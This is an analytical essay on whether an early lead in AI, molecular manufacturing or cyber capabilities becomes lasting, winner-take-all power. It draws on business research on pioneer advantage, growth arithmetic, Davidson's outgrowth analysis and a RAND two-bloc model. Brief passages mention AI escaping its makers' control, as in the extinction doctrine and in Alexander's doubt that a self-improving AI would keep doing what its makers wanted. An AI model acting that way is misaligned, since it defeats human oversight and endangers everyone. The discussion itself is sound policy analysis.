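# Concentration of power through AI, nanotechnology and cyber capabilities, and the first-mover argument

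## The argument and the terms it uses

The first-mover argument holds that whoever first masters certain technologies gains power far out of proportion to the head start, and that those who come later may never catch up. Writers make this claim most often about artificial intelligence (AI). Some extend it to molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building things molecule by molecule, and to cyber capabilities, the means of breaking into other people's computer systems and defending one's own. All three might qualify as "transformative technologies", meaning technologies able to change economies and the balance of power as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

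In ordinary usage, a first-mover advantage is a benefit, possibly a small one, that an actor has because it developed or used a technology before its rivals. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines it as a time-limited initial lead in AI capability, deployment or infrastructure. But the strong form of the argument requires a lead that lasts and that its owner can turn into control over everyone else.

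### The four premises

No single author sets the argument out in full. What follows is a reconstruction:

1. Mastery of one of these technologies gives its holder outsized power.
2. An early lead in the technology lasts or grows.
3. The leader can turn the lead into control over others before they respond.
4. A funder who develops the technology for everyone still keeps such a lead.

Therefore transformative technology tends to be winner-take-all: a small difference in performance or timing decides nearly the whole reward.

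Premises 1 to 3 have many advocates. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert statements into three camps, one of which, the "dominance doctrine", comes close to these premises. Its adherents expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain a self-reinforcing lead in AI research, turn that lead into new weapons and defences, and then neutralise its rivals easily. Premise 4 has no known founding text or originator. It concerns the case in which a government, foundation or company pays for the technology and intends to share the result with everyone.

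Premises 1 and 2 are independent. The atomic bomb gave the United States outsized power in 1945, but the Soviet Union had its own bomb four years later, so premise 1 held and premise 2 failed. The reverse is also possible, since a watchmaker may stay ahead of its competitors for a century without threatening any government.

Premise 3 depends on premise 1, because it assumes the leader already has some power, but it does not depend on premise 2. A lead that would otherwise close in two years can become permanent if the leader spends one of those years shutting down every rival programme by force. Amadori and colleagues include this step in their description of the dominance doctrine, in which the leader stops all other AI programmes by threat or military action and so cements its position. Premise 2 can also hold while premise 3 fails. Sytsma distinguishes the structural capacity for dominance,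 which comes from greater resources, from the political intent to exercise it. Even capacity and intent together may not be enough. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was stronger than its opponents by every measure but failed to get the political outcome it wanted.

"Winner-take-all" therefore covers two conclusions that depend on different premises. The economic conclusion, that the leader ends up with most of the income, requires premises 1 and 2. The political conclusion, that the leader ends up in charge, requires premises 1 and 3, and premise 2 supports it by giving the leader more time. Neither requires premise 4, which supports a third conclusion, that paying for the technology on everyone's behalf does not stop the funder from coming out ahead permanently. This third conclusion also requires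 premises 1 and 2, because a funder's lead matters only if it lasts and the technology is worth leading in.

Premise 4 can also fail while premises 1 to 3 all hold. For example, a technology could make any sole owner the ruler of the world, but its funder might publish every design, train engineers from every country and hand out working copies on the same day. The funder would then never have a lead, even though a lead would have been decisive. Whether real funders would or could do this is a separate question.

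The premises don't cover whether anyone ought to race. Mateusz splits the usual American case for racing China to advanced AI into four theses: (1) an AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage; (2) it would be good for the United States to have it; (3) the United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment; and (4) racing remains the best option even after rivals react. He observes that people mostly argue about the last and treat the rest as background. Only the first and third theses have much to do with premises 1 to 3. The other two are about values and strategy.

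The argument also tacitly assumes that the leader controls what it has built. Adherents of what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine largely agree with the dominance camp about how fast and how far AI will advance, but they expect people to lose control of it, in which case the first mover wins nothing. Adherents of the replacement doctrine reject premise 1 in its military form, because they expect AI to take over much human work without yielding any military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others.

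### The three technologies

AI is software for work that otherwise requires human thought, such as writing, planning, programming and recognising what is in a picture. The leading systems are models, which are very large sets of numbers that developers adjust by training on data. Training a model is expensive and copying it afterwards costs almost nothing, but running many copies at once takes a lot of hardware.

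Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do all or nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Authors draw the line in different places. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the decisions that very fast technological progress would force on people, uses a definition under which AGI matches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Sytsma works with a stronger idea, in which AI can replace people in every kind of production, so that a shortage of workers no longer limits what an economy can make. The difference matters for premise 1, since a system could meet the weaker definition and still leave its owner short of welders and electricians. (Sytsma also works through a version in which AI replaces people only imperfectly, and finds that a self-reinforcing lead remains possible.)

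Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, although some authors set the threshold at the combined intelligence of humanity. Many who expect it soon after AGI base that expectation on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more to building the next ones.

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of making products with machines that place molecules with atomic precision. *Looking Forward*, an introduction from the Foresight Institute, which promotes the idea, describes something like an automated factory, with conveyor belts and robot arms, but a million times smaller and working a million times faster. No one has built such a factory. The word "nanotechnology" now also covers simpler products, such as fine powders and coatings, but the first-mover argument is not about those.

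Cyber capabilities are the skills, tools and access needed to break into, disrupt or defend computer systems. A tool is typically code that exploits a flaw in software. Access is a way into a network, such as a stolen password or a hidden program left there for later use. Unlike AGI and molecular manufacturing, cyber capabilities already exist, and many states and criminal groups have them, so no one can now be the first to acquire them. A first-mover claim about them has to be about being first to make a major advance, such as gaining the ability to get into nearly any system at will.

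AI, nanotechnology and cyber capabilities are an odd group, linked mostly by their supposed effect on the balance of power. A 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Babbling on singleton governance*, lists AI and advanced nanotechnology among the breakthroughs that might give one state or company massive economic dominance, and cyber-warfare among those that might give it massive offensive dominance. The three also share some properties that tanks and steel mills lack.

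Trained AI models and hacking tools are easy to copy because they are files, and a molecular factory could, if its advocates are right, build another molecular factory. Each technology may also help to produce more of itself or of the others. AI can write the code for better AI and search software for flaws. Amadori and colleagues list cyberwarfare able to disable an enemy's means of retaliation among the things advanced AI might deliver, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that AI-driven research could bring forward. A good hacker can steal a rival's model, and a molecular factory could make computers. AI and cyber capabilities can also act at a distance, because code crosses borders without an army. Molecular manufacturing fits this description less well, because its designs could travel as data but someone at the other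 end would need a factory to use them.

Much of the dispute comes back to how easy the technology is to copy. Easy copying supports premise 1, because it lets whoever masters the technology become very powerful quickly, but it also counts against premise 2, because it lets a thief or an imitator catch up. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) summarised a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for an online reading group. One of the readers argued that a country leaving a joint AI project might only have to steal some thumb drives, whereas a country leaving a joint nuclear project has to build its own reactors and acquire its own fissile material.

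### Time lead and capability gap

"Being ahead" can refer to distance or to time. Suppose two friends drive the same route, and one leaves ten minutes before the other. In town both drive at 30 kilometres an hour, so the first car is 5 kilometres ahead. Once both are on the motorway at 120, the gap is 20 kilometres, but the second driver still passes every junction ten minutes after her friend.

The time lead is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's current level of capability. The capability gap is how much more the leader can do than the follower at the same moment. When progress speeds up, the capability gap can grow while the time lead stays the same.

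If capability is treated as a single number (a large simplification) that doubles every *d* months for both sides, and the follower trails by *T* months, the leader is 2^(*T*/*d*) times as capable as the follower. With a six-month lead, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable if the doubling time is twelve months, and eight times as capable if it is two months.

Bostrom's argument about AI relies on this effect. Grace reports that in the historical examples he considers, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. If progress accelerates steeply, even a project that starts only slightly behind may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on whether one power-seeking AGI would end up dominating the rest, also treats the outcome as depending on how quickly the first such system gains power relative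 to the time before the next one appears.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology to others by publication, trade, imitation, hiring or theft. Faster diffusion shortens the time lead because followers need less time to catch up. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo fairly paraphrased the view he was arguing against, which is that growth will be continuous and spread over many projects, that trade and theft will keep the others only slightly behind, and that coalitions will form against the leader. The AI researcher Paul Christiano took roughly that view in a guest contribution to Grace's summary. He wrote that new technologies usually diffuse, so anyone who expects AI to give a small group a decisive lead has to explain why AI is unusual. That burden of proof seems right, and it applies equally to molecular manufacturing and cyber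 capabilities.

### From Drexler to the present rivalry

In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman asked what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one as they liked. Eric Drexler, who co-founded the Foresight Institute, developed the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which also considered how machines that arrange atoms might affect the balance of power between states. The general vocabulary came later from Bostrom, who used "singleton" in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he added "decisive strategic advantage", an advantage large enough for complete world domination, and asked whether a single AI project would get to dictate the future.

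Russian president Vladimir Putin made a similar claim three years later. In a televised lesson on 1 September 2017, he told pupils that AI was the future of all humankind and that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credits him with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics.

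People who quote the line tend to omit the rest of what Putin said. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, reported that he also called a monopoly strongly undesirable and promised that Russia, if it led, would share its know-how with the entire world, as it does its nuclear technology. GantNews reported the same promise in slightly different words. Premise 4 concerns this kind of offer, and the nuclear comparison does little to support it, since Russia sells reactors abroad but keeps its warheads. GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"* reports that at a later conference in Moscow he warned against Western control of the field and promised a more ambitious Russian strategy.

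In *The emerging tech revolution*, a 2020 paper for the Atlantic Council, Manning called Putin "partly right". He saw an important first-mover advantage in AI, but not a race with a finish line at which the others lose and the game ends. He thought that a country's ability to absorb new technology would matter as well as its ability to invent it.

The stronger version became prominent in 2024. Mateusz traces the change to two essays, *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In the same year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. Amodei also proposed in his essay that a coalition of democracies share the benefits of powerful AI with more and more countries in exchange for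 their support. This differs from developing a technology for everyone, because the coalition can only set terms while it is ahead.

Companies have their own goals. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, was founded solely to build superintelligence, and Amadori and colleagues list Meta and Alibaba among the established firms that now also aim to build it. They also quote an Anthropic pitch to investors that plainly states premise 2: the companies that train the best models of 2025 and 2026 will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards.

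In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost, despite US export controls. Many people took this as proof that followers in AI catch up. A short companion piece to the RAND study, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, argues that this reads too much into R1, which was evidence only about the gap in model capabilities. A follower can close that gap while falling further behind in income.

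## First-mover advantage in ordinary markets

Business researchers have long studied whether followers catch up with first movers, and they have decades of data on razors, copiers and computers. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the standard advice from business schools and consultants was to be first, and few people asked for evidence, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, a 2026 history of the research.

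### How being first can pay

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988), the paper that made the term popular, reviewed the existing studies and found three ways in which a pioneer can gain: technological leadership, scarce assets and buyers' switching costs.

A pioneer may lead in technology because it wins a patent race or because it has had more practice. In many industries, unit costs follow a learning curve, falling by a roughly constant percentage each time a firm's total output doubles. Suppose the figure is 20 percent, and the pioneer has made 8,000 units by the time a rival finishes its 1,000th. The pioneer is three doublings ahead, so its unit cost is about half the rival's (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and it can undercut the rival and still make a profit. But if each firm then makes another 10,000 units, the totals are 18,000 and 11,000, so the pioneer is only about 0.7 doublings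 ahead and its unit cost is only about 15 percent lower. To keep its original cost advantage, the pioneer would have to keep making eight units for every one the rival makes.

A pioneer can also take scarce resources before anyone else wants them, such as the best ore, the best shop sites or long contracts with the few suppliers. Buyers who have trained their staff on the pioneer's product, or bought software to go with it, lose money by switching, so a later entrant's offer has to be better by more than that loss. Lieberman and Montgomery's later survey, *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), also includes network effects, in which a product becomes more useful as more people use it.

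They insist that none of this is automatic. They think a claim of first-mover advantage deserves suspicion unless it comes with a plausible mechanism for the case at hand. The same suspicion is warranted for claims about transformative technologies.

### What followers gain

Followers can avoid some of the pioneer's spending on research, teaching the first buyers what the product is for and, often, building infrastructure. Lieberman and Montgomery cite studies by the economist Edwin Mansfield in which imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65 percent of the pioneer's costs and duplicated 60 percent of them within four years. Learning curves also protected pioneers less than one would calculate. Lieberman studied 39 chemical processing industries with strong learning curves and found that followers could still enter late because knowledge of the processes spread.

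The pioneer also has to guess what buyers want and which design will work. A follower can wait until the industry settles on a design and so skip the failed experiments.

First movers can also suffer from inertia. A firm with money tied up in old plant is slow to replace its own products, partly because each new one takes sales from an old one. American Viscose, a rayon maker, failed to see that polyester could replace rayon. A change of technology can undo even a very successful pioneer. Digital Equipment Corporation led in minicomputers but failed when personal computers took over the market.

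Competitors have also become quicker to follow innovators into a market. Agarwal and Gort, as reported by Lieberman and Montgomery, studied 46 major innovations and found that the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations of 1967 to 1986.

### How often pioneers keep their markets

In the early 1990s most studies still found that pioneers had an advantage. Many drew on PIMS, a database in which companies reported on their own business units. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis distrusted it because of survivor bias, since it left out pioneers that no longer existed. People at a successful follower may also come to think of their business as the pioneer once the real one is gone. PIMS relied on one person at each business to say whether it had been "one of the pioneers", and 52 percent said it had.

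Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, instead reconstructed the history of 50 product categories and about 500 brands from old articles and books, preferring accounts that disinterested people had written at the time. They defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell in a category, which is often a different firm from the inventor or the builder of the first working model. They could not identify the pioneer in 14 categories, such as soap and flour, because the trade was too old, so their main figures cover the other 36. Of these, 17 were fairly recent consumer products, 12 came from a 1983 list of brands that had mostly stayed on top for sixty years, and 7 had famous pioneers. If anything, this selection should have favoured pioneers.

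| | Pioneers in PIMS | Pioneers in Golder and Tellis | Early leaders in Golder and Tellis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average market share | 29% | 10% | 28% |
| Share that failed | not covered | 47% | 8% |
| Share still leading the market | almost half | 11% | 53% |

Failed pioneers account for about half of the difference between the average market share Golder and Tellis found for pioneers and the higher figure in earlier studies. Golder and Tellis counted each of the 17 failed pioneers as having a share of zero, and the average rose from 10 to 19 percent when they left those firms out. They attributed the rest of the difference mainly to earlier researchers having mistaken followers for pioneers.

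"Early leaders" are the firms that had the largest share when a category began to grow quickly. They entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years after it in categories that began after the Second World War. Golder and Tellis credit their success to spotting an opportunity and committing large resources to it. The comparison is a little unfair to pioneers, because a firm can choose to be first but counts as an early leader only if it has already succeeded. Some of the early leaders' low failure rate therefore comes from the definition.

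Pioneers failed in 67 percent of the categories of durable goods, such as video recorders and dishwashers, and in 28 percent of the categories of non-durable goods. Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technological change in durable goods. In the post-war categories, the typical pioneer led its market for five years.

Lieberman and Montgomery object to how the study draws its categories. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines because 3M was selling its Thermofax copier nine years earlier. Lieberman and Montgomery reply that Xerox pioneered plain-paper copying, which they regard as a separate market. Both descriptions are accurate, but Golder and Tellis persuasively answer that if a category can be as narrow as one likes, every winner is the pioneer of something and no evidence could count against the advantage of pioneering. Today's leading AI company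 could likewise be called "first" if its category were drawn narrowly enough.

Later work mostly found similar results. As UCLA Anderson Review reports, VanderWerf and Mahon (1997) found that studies measuring success by market share were far more likely to favour pioneers. When they excluded those studies and some others with doubtful designs, the advantage disappeared. Boulding and Christen (2003) found that pioneers made higher profits for the first 12 to 14 years and lower profits after that. But in a study of money market funds, which are easy to copy, the first mover had 29 percent of the market on average, the second 19 percent and the third about 6 percent. It's hard to tell whether going first helps a firm or strong firms tend to go first. Lieberman's own view in 2026 is that first movers do badly on balance, although being first is better in some circumstances.

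### What winner-take-all means

A market may still be unevenly divided after its pioneer loses it, so "winner-take-all" needs a separate definition. In their encyclopedia entry *Winner-Take-All Society*, the economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook contrast winner-take-all markets with piece-rate pay. A worker paid by the piece who assembles 101 widgets in a week earns 1 percent more than a colleague who assembles 100. In a winner-take-all market, a difference that small can decide who gets rich.

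In a winner-take-all market, reward depends on relative performance, as Frank and Cook (1995) emphasise in *Winner-Take-All Markets*, and the top performer gets vastly more than even a close competitor. A reward can depend on rank without being winner-take-all. If an employer pays a bonus of 1,000 euros to the best salesperson and 990 to the next, hardly anyone would compete hard for the extra 10 euros. Because reward depends on relative performance, the ranking and the division of the prize stay the same if every contestant gets 10 percent better. Frank and Cook point out that contestants may therefore spend heavily on efforts that cancel out, and they compare rules against this, such as steroid bans in sport, to arms control.

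Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), which Frank and Cook cite, explains how such markets arise. Buyers must find that more of the second-best is a poor substitute for the best, and one seller must be able to serve many buyers cheaply. Two average surgeons can't replace a brilliant one, but even a brilliant surgeon can operate on only one patient at a time. Recording removed a similar limit for musicians, so the best can now reach many audiences at once. Frank and Cook's example from computing is the handful of software developers who replaced thousands of tax accountants.

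The first company to enter a winner-take-all market does not always win it. Remington Rand sold the first commercial mainframe computer, to the US Census Bureau, in 1951. IBM made its first sale two years later and dominated the market by 1955. Google is a more extreme example. It entered web search after other companies and has for years handled roughly nine in ten of the world's searches. Being first is the same as winning only when the contest is about timing, as in a patent race.

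Earning more because of size is also different from winning a winner-take-all market. A farm with a thousand times its neighbour's land may earn a thousand times as much, but only by selling a thousand times as much wheat, which is still piece-rate pay. Winner-take-all is also different from monopoly. A town's only water company has a monopoly without having narrowly beaten anyone, whereas bestselling novelists compete with thousands of others and may lose their place next year. For the first-mover argument, this means that even strong evidence of lopsided rewards in AI would not show that the present leader will collect them.

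### Electricity and cars

Even a runaway winner in a market usually gets only money. Scott Alexander argues this in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the fear that China might "win" at AI. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, and their companies still matter, but so do Toyota and Tesla, and the balance of power stayed roughly the same. Alexander says much the same of computers. He concludes that if AI is only as important as these technologies, being behind might decide a badly timed war, but otherwise a country can steal the technology and catch up.

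Alexander makes an exception for technologies that a country either has or lacks. When the United States built nuclear weapons, its enemies had only ordinary bombs, because no slightly worse version existed that could destroy half a city. When it built stealth bombers, its enemies had planes that were only slightly less stealthy. Alexander expects AI to resemble the stealth bomber, so that a country two years behind would have slightly worse AI. But the gap would be slight only if progress were slow. If capability doubled every four months, a two-year lead would make the leader's AI 64 times as capable.

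His history also needs a correction. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, argue that electricity did change the military balance, but slowly and through many separate uses, including wireless telegraphy, searchlights and submarine propulsion. It also raised the output of weapons factories. The benefits took decades because other things had to change first. In civilian factories, for example, replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy, and the large gains came only after owners rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor.

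The countries with a strong electrical industry gained most. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but its industry was too weak to exploit electricity fully. Its electricity output per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding and Dafoe therefore reject the idea that laggards inevitably catch up, which counts against Alexander's advice to steal the technology. But their example also gives little support to the first-mover argument, since Russia moved first and still fell behind.

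The usual reply to these comparisons is that a sufficiently good AI system could do research on AI, whereas electricity and cars didn't speed up their own improvement. Alexander accepts that this would change things. He writes that with a strong enough feedback loop, a six-month lead could turn overnight into fusion power and starships. He doubts that this will happen while computing hardware is so often the bottleneck, and if it did, he doesn't expect the AI to keep doing what its makers wanted.

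The reply is incomplete, because engineers have long used computers to design better computers, yet computers still spread. A feedback loop extends a lead only if it adds to the lead faster than copying reduces it. In some of Sytsma's simulations of AI competition, the early lead fades, while in others the feedback passes a threshold and even a modest lead grows very large. Reinvested profits can also create this feedback without self-improving AI. Samsung is a mild example from ordinary markets. For several generations of memory chips, it used the high profits from launching each generation first to pay for the next.

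### From a market lead to lasting power

For a first-mover advantage of the commercial kind to become lasting power, a technology would have to meet four conditions.

1. *Followers can't copy it quickly and cheaply.* Mansfield's imitators saved about a third of the pioneer's costs. The leader needs secrets that keep, or control of some input that nobody can do without.
2. *Leading in one generation helps the leader win the next.* This is where many pioneers fail. European mobile operators that pioneered the second generation of networks, for instance, lost their advantage in both market share and profit when the third arrived.
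3. *The leader has everything else the technology needs.* Russia lacked the electrical industry. Lieberman and Montgomery describe a similar failure among makers of chip-printing tools, who were first with a new generation but did badly when the masks and chemicals that other firms supplied were not ready.
4. *The lead gives its owner power over people who don't want to buy.* A company with nine-tenths of a market still answers to courts and tax collectors. Its technology would have to supply means of coercion, and followers with a slightly worse version would have to be nearly as helpless as those with none.

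## When a lead grows and when it closes

Simple arithmetic goes a long way towards showing when feedback outruns copying and when copying wins.

### A head start that never changes

A leader who stays three months ahead is about 1.7 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every four months, 8 times as capable if it doubles every month, and about 90 times as capable if it doubles every two weeks. The ratio is 2^(*T*/*d*), where *T* is the time lead and *d* is the doubling time.

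A lead can therefore be permanent without growing. If capability doubles every four months for fifty years and the follower stays three months behind, the leader is 1.7 times as capable as the follower throughout. The capability gap widens if progress speeds up and narrows if it slows. If capability came to double only every three years, a three-month lead would make the leader 6 percent more capable, and if progress stopped, the follower would catch up three months later.

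Someone who predicts that the leader in AI will "pull away" may thus be predicting only that progress will speed up for everyone. (Whether AI research really is speeding up is a matter for measurement.)

### Growth that feeds on size

Tom Davidson applies similar reasoning to whole economies in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls speculative. He asks whether the country leading in AI could come to produce more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

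In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. An economy eight times the size of another stays eight times the size if both grow at the same rate. AGI combined with robots able to do physical work could change this, because a country could then spend its output on making more labour. The extra labour would produce more output, which could be spent on still more labour, and the growth rate itself would rise.

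Davidson illustrates this with hyperbolic growth:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is the economy's starting size, *t* is time in years and *k* is a constant. The formula follows from the assumption that an economy's growth rate is *k* times its size, so an economy that is 25 percent larger also grows 25 percent faster. With *k* = 0.01, a leader that starts at 1 and a follower that starts at 0.8 develop like this:

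| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 90 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 |
| 99 | 100 | 3.85 | 26 |

The follower stays exactly 25 years behind the leader, reaching size 1 in year 25, size 2 in year 75 and size 10 in year 115. The gap in size changes little for the first fifty years, but then the leader seems to pull out of reach. Hyperbolic growth widens this gap for the same reason that a shrinking doubling time does.

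The formula can't hold up to year 100, when it divides by zero and the leader's output becomes infinite. Real factories take time to build, and energy and materials are limited. Whether the lead lasts depends on how the acceleration ends. Suppose growth stops speeding up once an economy reaches size 10, and continues at 10 percent a year from there. The leader reaches that size 25 years before the follower, and once both have reached it, the leader stays about 12 times as large for as long as the growth lasts. But if no economy can grow beyond size 10, the follower gets there 25 years after the leader and the two are equal.

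Davidson says output would have to double every couple of years for one country to produce nearly everything. At today's growth rate of about 3 percent, an economy 50 percent larger than its rival is roughly 14 years ahead. If both economies later double every two years and the leader stays 14 years ahead, it will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. Davidson thinks AI labour and physical infrastructure could plausibly double in weeks at the limits of technology.

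He also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed growth up significantly. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which reviews a dozen arguments on both sides, puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth (roughly ten times the rate typical of rich economies today) this century at about even. According to the review, people who object that physical limits or scarce inputs would soon stop such growth rarely work out how much growth those limits would allow. But the review also says its estimate doesn't deserve much confidence, because it applies economic models well outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. The same caution applies to the table above.

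### When the follower copies

The example so far assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Suppose that copying also lets the follower close 5 percent of the remaining gap each year, with the gap measured as the logarithm of the ratio. The ratio then falls from 1.25 to about 1.02 by year 80. It rises again after that, but only to about 1.15 by year 99, compared with 26 without copying.

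The gap starts to widen when the leader's growth rate passes 5 percent a year, which happens in year 80. As a rule of thumb, a small gap keeps shrinking as long as the percentage of it that copying removes each year is higher than the leader's growth rate. At 3 percent growth, even slow imitators catch up. By Mansfield's figure, 60 percent of patented innovations were duplicated within four years, which corresponds, very loosely, to a copying rate of 23 percent a year. At that rate, a small gap would close if the leader grew as fast as any large economy has sustained, but it would widen if the leader's economy doubled every year.

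The example's most debatable assumption is that the copying rate stays fixed while growth accelerates. If the follower has AI nearly as good as the leader's, its reverse engineering should speed up too, and working from a finished product is usually easier than inventing it. A follower that has to rely on human engineers will need about as long as it does today to take a machine apart and understand it, and by then the leader may have replaced that machine several times. Much therefore depends on whether the follower can buy, build or steal good AI during the race.

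### Can one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson considers four objections to his argument: trade, the lack of self-sufficiency, technological diffusion and the danger of setting a precedent.

Countries that trade with each other grow as a unit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country got AGI at once and the United States stopped trading, other countries could trade among themselves and grow faster. A country that wants to outgrow the rest therefore has to start with more than half of world output.

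Davidson thinks a lead in AI might take the United States past half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent, because the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's would go from 1 to 3 now to 8 to 3. The comparison is generous, since Britain started from a tiny share and never came near half. A bloc seems a more realistic candidate, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. China might also pass half if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-out.

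The self-sufficiency objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for instance, are made in steps spread across many countries, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson replies with an example in which a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could also cut its ties gradually, or threaten to cut them to get a trade deal that lets it keep pulling ahead. If output eventually doubles every week, he argues, dominance would be well worth a few weeks of slower growth.

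This works only if the break hurts both sides about equally. Suppose the leader starts with 60 percent of world output and loses two-thirds of it, while the others lose only one-third of theirs. The leader then has 20 percent of the original world output and the others have about 27 percent, so the others can outgrow the leader.

Davidson finds the objection from diffusion, that followers can copy a leader's technology, the most convincing. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed. DeepSeek built R1 by copying and improving on training techniques from American companies. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a graph showing how performance rose with the computing power used to answer a question, and Davidson thinks even this made such systems much easier to reproduce. Customers who buy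 access to an AI can train their own models on its output, and those who buy a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

He adds a less obvious reason to expect diffusion. AI would make thinking abundant, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services to, say, German manufacturers, whose workers would follow the AI's instructions to build new kinds of robots. If several AI companies competed for this business, the manufacturers might keep most of the gains. Either way, the robots would be in Germany, and so would any robots they could build.

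To stop diffusion, a government would have to block sales that make its own companies rich. This would make the country poorer in the short run in return for a larger share of the world economy later, and many Americans would dislike shutting out other democracies. Davidson thinks such an effort is most likely if a bloc of democracies extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries, or if a small group seizes power and has AI systems run the state. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to block diffusion, and he doesn't know whether any country would.

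The objection about precedent is more puzzling. If 100 people each control 1 percent of the world economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, nothing stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson answers that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government to prevent part of it from splitting off. Members might also bind themselves with AI-enabled commitments, or take the risk. The answer about government is convincing for a country but less so for an alliance, and the candidate with more than half of world output today is an alliance.

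### Resources nobody owns yet

A leader might also outgrow the others by taking resources nobody has claimed. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest could have a far larger economy than any on Earth. Davidson distinguishes growth of this kind from a gain in share. A country with 60 percent of world output that takes 60 percent of the resources in space still has a 60 percent share. Its share rises only if space is winner-take-all, and he leaves open whether it is.

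The other effect can occur without a winner-take-all contest. A follower eventually catches up with a leader that has reached the limits of technology, as in the example where neither economy could grow past size 10. But if the leader has taken 90 percent of the solar system's resources by then, the follower's economy will remain smaller even with equal technology. A temporary technological lead can therefore give the leader a permanent advantage in resources, provided that others let it keep them.

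Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. He supposes it has a temporary monopoly on the best AI, physical capital worth 1 trillion dollars and nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about 400 trillion dollars of capital. To overtake it, the company would have to double its factories and robots every month, since nine doublings turn 1 trillion into 512 trillion. Davidson estimates that doubling would take about a year just after AGI, so he thinks the company would probably fail. In a later note he calls the scenario somewhat more plausible, because the company might start expanding only after its AI had improved much further.

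### RAND's model of two blocs

Sytsma built a model for RAND that includes both copying and feedback. Its purpose is to find out when a head start becomes a decisive economic advantage, meaning a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower's policies can't restore the balance. The model tracks three gaps between a leading bloc and a following bloc: technology (*x*), meaning how good their AI is; deployment (*z*), meaning how much of the economy's work the AI does; and hardware (*h*), meaning the chips, data centres and power that run it. Each gap is a logarithm, so zero means the blocs are level. Technology and deployment, together with ordinary capital, determine the gap in income (*y*).

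During a head start of 3 to 24 months, the leader gets an outside boost to all three gaps. After the boost fades, the yearly changes are, with some of the symbols simplified:

- Technology: *ax* + *βz*
- Deployment: *ρx* − *bz*, minus a penalty when *z* exceeds *h*
- Hardware: *μy* − *ch*

The most important number is *a*. If it is negative, copying shrinks the technology gap, and a value of −0.14 halves the gap in about five years. If it is positive, better AI helps its owner build better AI faster than others can copy it, so the gap grows on its own. The terms *b* and *c* shrink the gaps in deployment and hardware. The other terms connect the gaps. *β* is how much the leader learns from using its AI widely, *ρ* is how strongly better AI leads to wider use, and *μ* is how much of the extra income goes into hardware.

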